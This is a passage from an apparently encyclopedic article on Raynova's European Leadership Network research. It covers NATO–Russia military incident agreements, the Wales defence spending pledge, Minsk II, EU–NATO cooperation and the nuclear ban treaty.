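The most ambitious option was an agreement between NATO and Russia. A single set of rules would suit an alliance whose ships and aircraft often operate in mixed groups, and a standing working group could investigate disputed incidents. But some allies would see negotiations as a sign that NATO was ready to accept Russia's actions in Ukraine. It was unclear whether NATO had the legal power to sign for its members, and states with an INCSEA might neglect it once they had something broader. It would also be hard to include Finland, Sweden, Ukraine and Belarus in the talks. Even supporters at the workshop thought it would be nearly impossible for the allies to agree to start negotiating.

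Amending the Vienna Document would bring in all of these countries. Its procedure for hazardous incidents applies only after an incident has happened, and no state had ever used it. Poland, backed by nine other states, had proposed strengthening it. The authors thought the OSCE was too large and divided to write detailed rules for pilots and captains, but better suited to reporting and investigating incidents. But any change required consensus, and Russia showed no interest.

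Agreements between Russia and individual states would avoid the need for consensus. Governments could copy the American INCSEA and DMA almost word for word, which would be quick, or modernise them first. For modernised versions, the authors recommended borrowing from rules the United States and China agreed in 2014 and 2015, which include procedures for warning areas around live firing.

Coverage would still have gaps, though. States near Russia might worry that Moscow would use separate talks to split them from the rest of NATO, and Moscow might not bother with countries whose forces it considered insignificant. Some workshop participants saw no need for more agreements because the existing ones covered every country with significant military activity in the region. Others pointed to Poland and Romania, and the group came to agree that those two could benefit from new agreements.

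The authors also proposed restarting part of the CAI, the air traffic system that NATO and Russia had shared until 2014. They suggested reconnecting its centres in Warsaw and Moscow and adding one in the Baltic states. Both sides would then have a common record of flights for settling disputes about an incident. This would work only if the system carried the military data it had previously lacked, and governments worried about what this might reveal about their air defences. One workshop participant noted that many allies had declined to join the CAI.

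Experts largely agreed on measures for civil aviation, but the problem was getting air forces to apply them. Besides sharing radar data, states could publish how their military pilots interpret "due regard" for civil aircraft, and ICAO could keep a database of near collisions.

The last option was to let naval officers discuss encounters at existing conferences, such as the International Seapower Symposium in the United States. These meetings are less political than the NATO–Russia Council, but Russia had missed the most recent ones.

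### The recommendations and their critics

Kulesa and colleagues thought that agreements among many states would do the most good, but considered them so unlikely that they recommended only further study by experts. In the short term, they wanted governments to make sure their forces knew the existing rules, to show "zero tolerance" for reckless commanders, to continue the expert talks on the Baltic and to consider reviving the CAI. They also called for a new generation of bilateral agreements.

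It was not clear who would negotiate those agreements. The authors named the United States and Russia as the obvious countries to start, Britain as a possible leader in Europe, and Poland as a candidate among the states near Russia. But they had found the Americans cautious at best about modernising their agreement and the British unconvinced that they needed anything more. Their best answer was for political leaders to take a closer interest, because those leaders would have to deal with the aftermath of any military mistake.

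Many of the military and defence officials they interviewed disliked that idea. The officials were confident they could manage incidents themselves and hinted that politicians and journalists made this harder. After Russian aircraft flew close to the USS Donald Cook in the Baltic in April 2016, the United States released video of the encounter, and Secretary of State John Kerry said the ship could have shot the aircraft down. Some Russian media had boasted that an earlier encounter frightened the ship's crew. Such statements put pressure on both governments to respond harshly next time.

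Kulesa and colleagues report that other workshop participants thought publicity about the agreements might calm exaggerated fears of war. The two views are partly compatible, because a government can tell the public what the rules are and how often the navies meet while still handling individual complaints in private.

Rules of this kind work best against mistakes and are less effective against deliberate provocation. The authors heard during their research that Russia intended some apparently reckless flying as a message to NATO. Teaching pilots the rules would achieve little in such cases, because the pilots were doing what their commanders wanted. One workshop participant suggested that Russia created incidents to force other states to negotiate. Kulesa and colleagues replied that Russia had already made its displeasure clear and would gain little by repeating itself. This argument may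 not have persuaded Moscow, since NATO continued the patrols that Russia objected to.

Two encounters in 2018 show the limits of the rules. In the Black Sea, Russian jets flew close to a British destroyer, HMS Duncan, several times over several hours, although Britain and Russia had an INCSEA. That September, a Chinese destroyer came within about 40 metres of an American one in the South China Sea, even though both countries had accepted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a set of safety procedures and signals that 21 Pacific states agreed in 2014. Anthony points out that neither INCSEAs nor CUES were designed to manage a challenge to a navy's presence. They may still help, since a pilot ordered to intimidate a ship does not want to hit it, and agreed signals make a collision less likely.

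*Russia and NATO* (2018), a European Leadership Network (ELN) report on deterrence, deals with the wider problem. It describes their relationship as dangerously unstable, partly because Russia relies on unpredictability to keep its opponents off balance, and recommends that both sides build crisis management into their military planning. ELN's web page lists no authors, and there is no evidence that Raynova worked on the report.

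### Developments to 2019

On an undated page about its impact, the European Leadership Network says its work directly affected at least one NATO country's decision to start talks with Russia on updating an INCSEA, but it does not name the country. It also says that several agreements, including the British one, changed in line with its advice. The British example is weak evidence of influence, because Britain began its review in 2014, two years before the study appeared. In June 2019, Anthony described Britain and Russia as still finalising the update. The Netherlands was also planning an update.

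Progress was clearer in civil aviation. The European Leadership Network's *Lessons Learned?* (2018), which Frear wrote alone as a follow-up to the 2016 study, reported that most of the important military powers in the Baltic expert talks had published their principles of due regard by April 2018. Frear judged the American–Russian arrangement over Syria "remarkably successful" and credited near-constant telephone contact and flexibility about the rank of the officers who spoke. But on 29 January 2018 a Russian fighter came within five feet of an American reconnaissance aircraft over the Black Sea. Frear argued that such intercepts defeated Russia's own purpose, because an escalation would probably bring more military activity to its borders.

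In October 2018 the European Leadership Network (ELN) published a more reassuring assessment, *Russia-West Incidents in the Air and at Sea 2016-2017*, based partly on a list of encounters compiled at the University of Pittsburgh. It found that militaries now treated many encounters as routine and managed them professionally, where similar encounters would once have caused a media sensation. A small number remained dangerous. ELN's web page names no authors, but Anthony credits the report to Raynova and Kulesa. If that is correct, the report is her latest known publication, released three months after her summary of the Western Balkans meeting.

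The finding is about how people handled encounters, not how many there were. Reported incidents rose from under 300 in 2014 to nearly 500 in 2019, according to a count that Graef and Oliker (2025) cite in *A Three-Body Problem*, an analysis for the Deep Cuts Commission, an arms control group.

The October report also addressed the lack of an agreed definition of a hazardous incident, a problem the 2016 study had raised. It proposed looking at breaches of international law, such as airspace violations, other dangerous manoeuvres close to ships and aircraft, and unusually aggressive acts, such as simulated attacks on another country's territory. It also suggested counting actions that break INCSEA or DMA rules, arguably even when the states involved have no such agreement. Russia could fairly object to being judged by rules it had not agreed to follow with a particular country, but the idea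 fits NATO's practice of using INCSEA signals in all its operations near Russian forces. The report again called for agreements between Russia and both Poland and Romania, which still had none, and proposed a handbook of good practice.

Because the INCSEAs are nearly identical, Anthony suggested that governments discuss updates to all of them together. He also explored a single measure for all European waters, drawing on experience with CUES, which any navy can use. He expected states to reject limits on where their ships could go, or a duty to announce movements in advance, but thought technical rules for safe encounters would not raise the same objection.

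### Since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made most of these reforms much less likely. It also led Finland to join NATO in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. Membership brings their forces under NATO's common practice when they serve on its missions, but does not by itself give either country an agreement with Russia.

It is unclear how many INCSEAs and DMAs still operate in 2026. The American and Russian navies were still holding yearly meetings as of May 2021. Russia's complaint that Denmark would not discuss an INCSEA suggests that Moscow still sees some use in such agreements, or at least in offering them.

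These agreements are poorly suited to incursions like those of autumn 2025. In September at least 19 Russian drones, apparently all unarmed, entered Poland from Belarus. Polish and allied forces shot down up to four of them, the first time NATO had destroyed Russian drones over a member's territory. An INCSEA does not apply over land, and the DMA procedure for stray aircraft relies on radio contact with a crew, which drones do not have aboard. Later that month three Russian aircraft flew 10 kilometres into Estonian airspace and stayed for 12 minutes. The DMA procedure would have suited that case if the aircraft had entered by mistake, but NATO judged that they had not.

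Drones also make it harder to tell who is responsible for an incident. When drone sightings disrupted several European airports that autumn, many people suspected Russia. Later investigations found no clear link, and some of the objects were not drones. Graef and Oliker warn that a government that blames the wrong state and responds with force could start a cycle in which each side sees the other as the aggressor. They think formal cooperation with Russia on drones is unlikely soon, so they recommend steps that NATO and EU countries can take by themselves, such as better detection, common rules on when to fire, and a clear division of work between police and armed forces.

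They do see some room for communication. Belarus, Russia's ally, warned Poland that the drones were coming.

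## Her writing on defence spending, Ukraine, EU–NATO relations and nuclear disarmament

Raynova's other publications are about political decisions: how much to spend on defence, how to settle the war in the Donbas, how the EU and NATO should work together, and how to respond to a treaty banning nuclear weapons. They are better at explaining why governments disagreed than how they could agree.

### NATO's spending pledge

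At a summit in Wales in September 2014, NATO leaders promised to stop cutting their defence budgets and to aim to raise them as their economies grew. They also aimed to move towards spending 2% of GDP on defence within a decade, with a fifth of that going on major equipment and research. NATO defence ministers had already endorsed both targets in 2006, according to Friends of Europe's *Why NATO's defence pledge matters*.

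Five months after the summit, Kearns and Raynova, then a research associate, examined the 2015 budget plans of 14 members, excluding the United States, in *The Wales Pledge Revisited*. The European Leadership Network summarised the results by country.

| Plan for 2015 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Spend 2% of GDP | Estonia |
| Spend more, but less than 2% | Latvia, Lithuania, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Romania |
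| No change | France |
| Spend less | Bulgaria, Canada, Germany, Hungary, Italy, United Kingdom |

Europe's three largest defence budgets were flat or falling, and most of the countries increasing theirs were small. The authors therefore saw little sign that Europe's long decline in defence spending was ending.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, republished their conclusions as *Six European Members of NATO Will Cut Defense Spending* (2015). One of the six was Canada, so the headline is wrong to call them all European. Its accusation that they were breaking the Wales agreement was fair, because the promise to stop making cuts applied immediately. The 2% target had a later deadline, so Poland, which was just below it and planned to reach it in 2016, had kept to the agreement.

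Raynova and Kearns treated budgets as evidence of how threatened each government felt. The Baltic states, Poland, Norway and Romania were spending more because of the crisis in Ukraine, while Bulgaria and Hungary were not. Italy was cutting its budget despite the disorder in Libya. The Netherlands had raised its budget markedly, so distance from Russia did not fully explain the differences.

But a government that feels threatened may still lack the money to spend more on defence. EUISS's *Defence spending in Europe* (2015), a brief from the EU's security think tank, notes that the south-western countries that had not reacted were often those the financial crisis had hit hardest. The brief, published three months after Raynova and Kearns's, also credits the Wales pledge with having already reversed the downward trend.

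Raynova and Kearns had read the plans for 2015 correctly, but events soon favoured the more hopeful view, and the decline in spending ended sooner than they expected. In July 2015 Britain promised to spend 2% of GDP on defence for the rest of the decade, making it one of only five members that met the target. Much larger increases followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June 2025 NATO leaders agreed to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% for defence as NATO defines it and 1.5% for related purposes such as civil preparedness and the arms industry. NATO's estimates for 2025 put all its European members at 2% or more, according to BISI's *NATO's 5% Target*.

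Their main recommendation was that allies share more of the work, because none of the 14 had the money or public support to modernise its forces fully by itself. Higher budgets weaken that argument, but 31 separate armed forces can still duplicate each other's purchases.

### The war in eastern Ukraine

Raynova's two articles of 2016 concern Minsk II, the agreement that Germany and France brokered in February 2015 while Ukrainian forces were losing a battle at Debaltseve, in the Donbas. Nine of its 13 points deal with matters such as the ceasefire, heavy weapons and prisoners. The other four are political, and Allan (2020), in *The Minsk Conundrum*, traces the deadlock to them:

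- Articles 4 and 12 provide for local elections in the separatist areas, under Ukrainian law and OSCE standards, with the separatists having a say in the arrangements.
- Article 9 lets Ukraine begin to regain control of its border with Russia on the day after those elections. It regains full control only after a wider political settlement.
- Article 11 requires a new Ukrainian constitution by the end of 2015 and a permanent law on "special status". The separatist areas would get their own militias and a role in appointing prosecutors and courts.

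Ukraine wanted Russian forces to withdraw and control of its border restored before elections were held in the Donbas. Russia wanted the elections and autonomy first, which would have let its allies there obstruct Ukraine's ties with the West. The order of steps in the text favoured Russia.

In *Should Ukraine agree to 'imperfect' local elections in the Donbass?* (2016), Raynova looked at the local elections that Ukraine had just held in the territory it controlled. They mattered because the Donbas vote was supposed to follow the same law. OSCE observers had found the campaign competitive and well organised, but Raynova pointed out that people who had fled the war could not vote, and that problems with printed materials had delayed the vote in two cities. She also noted that candidates in three other cities faced accusations of buying votes, and that nobody had acted against the wealthy businessmen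 who paid for campaigns.

She expected such faults to be worse in the separatist areas, where lower standards would help the separatist leaders entrench themselves. Russia's ambassador to the OSCE was already citing the faults as a reason not to apply Ukrainian law there. Raynova wanted Kyiv to correct them and take an active part in preparing the Donbas elections. This would give the separatists less to object to and Western governments less excuse to relax the rules.

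Her underlying argument was that neither Ukraine nor its allies were prepared to end the war by force, which left only a political settlement. This overlooks Russia, which had already used its army to win better terms. After its troops routed a Ukrainian force at Ilovaisk in August 2014, Russia got clauses on special status and local elections into the first Minsk agreement.

American, French and German officials also thought the elections could work in Ukraine's favour. According to the Atlantic Council, they believed Ukraine could write strict conditions into its election law, including the departure of Russian troops, and would not have to hold the elections if Russia did not meet those conditions.

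Iuliia Prudnyk made the case against in a 2016 commentary for SIPRI, arguing that a workable plan would have begun with peacekeeping and disarmament, followed by three to five years without fighting, and only then elections. The separatists wanted to exclude some Ukrainian parties, the Ukrainian media and more than 1.5 million displaced people. In a poll Prudnyk cites, 74% of Ukrainians opposed carrying out parts of the agreement before Ukraine began to regain its territory.

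In early 2016, Kyiv would not accept elections without full security, according to *Ukrainian Says No Elections Without Full Security in Donetsk-Luhansk*. Its conditions included Ukrainian or international control of the border. These demands were reasonable if the vote was to be free, but they reversed the order of steps in the agreement Ukraine had signed.

Raynova had moved towards this view by May 2016, when the European Leadership Network published her article *The Minsk II Process in 2016*. She now thought elections that summer were unlikely and wanted the parties to improve security first. The two governing parties in Kyiv had 222 seats between them and needed independents to pass anything. Russia gained from delay, since a frozen conflict would keep Ukraine from moving closer to the EU. The EU was losing its unity, with the French and German foreign ministers increasingly willing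 to accept elections below OSCE standards. She urged Western governments not to accept such elections, and not to press Ukraine on the political steps until the region was safe.

She also saw promise in a plan associated with Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian politician close to Putin. Under it, interim leaders acceptable to Kyiv, Moscow and the separatists would run the two regions until elections. Raynova admitted that the reputations of the proposed leaders had damaged the plan, but thought suitable people could be found. The larger problem is that if Moscow benefited from delay, as she argued, it had little reason to accept anyone Kyiv trusted.

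Raynova described Russia as a guarantor of Minsk II but not a party to it. Allan notes that the text never mentions Russia, although Russia's ambassador to Ukraine signed it, and that Moscow used this omission to avoid responsibility. Allan also rejects the search for a middle position, arguing that Ukraine either made its own decisions or did not. Allan thinks Western governments should have used the Minsk process mainly to contain the fighting. Raynova gave similar advice in May 2016.

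Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, made a case for keeping Minsk II, even as a bad agreement, in *Minsk II's future looks bleak, but what alternative?* (2017), another commentary for the European Leadership Network. He argued that if Kyiv walked out, EU members tired of sanctions would push harder to end them, and Germany might not return to new talks.

On 21 February 2022 Putin recognised the two separatist republics as independent states, and the next day he said the Minsk agreements no longer existed. Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February. The elections Raynova wrote about never took place. Russia had kept the conflict unresolved for almost six years after her second article, much as she expected, but she did not consider in either article that it might then start a far larger war.

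### Cooperation between the EU and NATO

In July 2016 the EU and NATO signed a joint declaration on closer cooperation, and that December their members approved 42 specific actions. In *EU-NATO Relations*, Himmrich and Raynova (2017) assessed the first months of this effort. They interviewed officials from both organisations and member states, and focused on military exercises and help for the security forces of partner countries such as Ukraine, Georgia and Tunisia.

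The main political obstacle to EU–NATO cooperation dated from 2004, when Cyprus joined the EU. Turkey, a NATO member, does not recognise the Cypriot government, and both organisations take decisions by consensus. Since then, their ambassadors had been able to discuss only the EU's military mission in Bosnia at formal meetings. The two organisations were supposed to hold a joint exercise every four years but had held only one, in 2003.

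Staff had found ways around this. Ambassadors met informally to discuss other subjects. Officials arranged for each organisation to run its own exercises, using similar scenarios set in the same imagined crisis. NATO would lead in 2017 and the EU in 2018. The exercises were divided into modules, so EU countries outside NATO could join some parts without seeing NATO's classified plans. Both organisations would practise responses to "hybrid" threats, which combine military pressure with methods such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

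Himmrich and Raynova already considered this progress a success. Their judgement was early, because neither exercise had yet happened, and the officials who described the progress were often responsible for it. Both exercises later went ahead.

Work in partner countries had advanced less. The EU and NATO were still listing what each did there, and had not decided whether they mainly wanted to help those countries or to show that they could cooperate with each other. Development money also made up about 90% of the EU's planned budget for external assistance, and EU rules barred its use for military purposes.

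The report is most useful on the practical problems that would have remained even if Turkey and Cyprus had settled their dispute. Few European Commission staff had security clearance, and the Commission lacked enough secure telephones and email accounts. The declaration had no budget or staff of its own. A government's delegations to the EU and NATO, both in Brussels, might not tell each other what they were doing. Governments could fix these problems, and the authors asked them to pay for clearances, secure communications and permanent coordinators.

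They also wanted the two organisations to plan and fund projects together, perhaps through an independent agency to get around objections from countries belonging to only one of them. This seems optimistic, since a government that blocked direct cooperation would have had reason to object to an agency designed to avoid its veto. In June 2017 the European Leadership Network reported that 62 European public figures had endorsed the recommendations, but also that relations between Turkey and several EU states were getting worse.

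*Between the Berlaymont and the Glass Palace* (2026), a study by the Dutch think tank HCSS, finds that EU–NATO cooperation improved markedly after the invasion of Ukraine, especially on arms production and support for Kyiv. It attributes part of the improvement to the Biden administration's close contacts with EU leaders, and finds that the relationship has changed considerably in Donald Trump's second term. The dispute between Turkey and Cyprus is still an obstacle, but Finland and Sweden now belong to both organisations, leaving only four EU members outside NATO.

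The Western Balkans meeting that Raynova summarised in July 2018 also covered the EU's role in European security. According to the European Leadership Network, officials from most Balkan countries discussed whether the EU was doing enough in the region and whether better economic links would make it safer.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to develop, test, make, possess or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another country station them on their territory. UNIDIR's *The New Treaty Taking Stock* (2017) reports that 122 states voted to adopt it in July 2017, while the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The Carnegie Endowment found that most of the other states that had declined to support the negotiations relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection.

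Many supporters had lost patience with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It allows the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain to keep nuclear weapons for the time being but requires them to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire any.

Shetty and Raynova edited a collection on the new treaty, *Breakthrough or Breakpoint?*, in December 2017. Ten specialists wrote its nine main chapters, and Shetty alone wrote the conclusion, including its recommendations. The editors wrote the introduction together, presenting both sides without choosing between them. In it, they correctly expected the treaty to enter into force and its opponents to keep opposing it.

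Ritchie's chapter in *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) is the most favourable to the treaty. Ritchie argued that campaigners had stopped trying to persuade nuclear-armed governments directly and were instead working to change what the rest of the world considers acceptable. If nuclear weapons lose their legitimacy, governments will find it harder to justify keeping them. Daryl Kimball, an American arms control advocate, conceded that the treaty would not eliminate any weapons by itself but thought it could strengthen the norm against using them.

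Other contributors explained the opposition to a ban. Nikolai Sokov wrote that Russia, like the United States, believed disarmament could come only through gradual reductions. Hirofumi Tosaki reported Japan's view that a ban would solve none of Asia's security problems and would weaken Japan's own protection. Matthew Harries warned that an uncompromising campaign might drive American allies to defend nuclear deterrence more firmly.

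The treaty's effect depends largely on whether stigma can influence governments that have not signed it. Supporters cite the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons, but no state relied on landmines to prevent its destruction. The treaty could also put more public pressure on NATO's members than on Russia, which is a serious objection from NATO's point of view. Emil Dall found strong support for disarmament in Norway and the Netherlands, while Sokov found a broad consensus in Russia for keeping nuclear weapons.

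In her conclusion, Shetty called the treaty a symptom of the division over disarmament rather than its cause. She asked nuclear-armed states to soften their language and consider attending the treaty's meetings as observers.

*Reflections and recommendations*, a commentary published in May 2018, elaborates on ideas from a workshop in Seoul that March. European Sources Online credits it to Shetty and Raynova, but ELN's page lists only Shetty. It mainly argues that the nuclear ban treaty and the NPT are compatible, but that trying to harmonise them is futile because the first is an outright ban and the second a "half-way house". It therefore recommends that the nuclear powers stop treating the ban as a rival to the NPT and do more to meet their own obligations. It suggests they could take weapons off high alert, deploy fewer of them and reduce their stockpiles. Groups of two or three states,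 such as India and Pakistan, could also promise each other not to use nuclear weapons first.

The commentary called most urgently for the United States and Russia to extend New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. They extended it in 2021 for the five years the treaty allowed, and it expired in February 2026. The commentary also expressed low expectations for the next NPT review conference and suggested that an agreed final document should not be the only measure of success. The pandemic delayed the conference until August 2022, and it ended without an agreed document, as the European Leadership Network's *Commentary pack 2023* (2023) notes.

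The ban treaty has been in force since January 2021 and, as of 2026, has more than 70 members. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. *Why the NPT and TPNW must work together to prevent nuclear insecurity*, published by the European Leadership Network, proposes regular talks between the two treaties' conferences on subjects such as verification and the humanitarian effects of nuclear war. The talks would set aside whether nuclear deterrence is legitimate. The 2018 commentary had identified deterrence as the biggest difference between the treaties.
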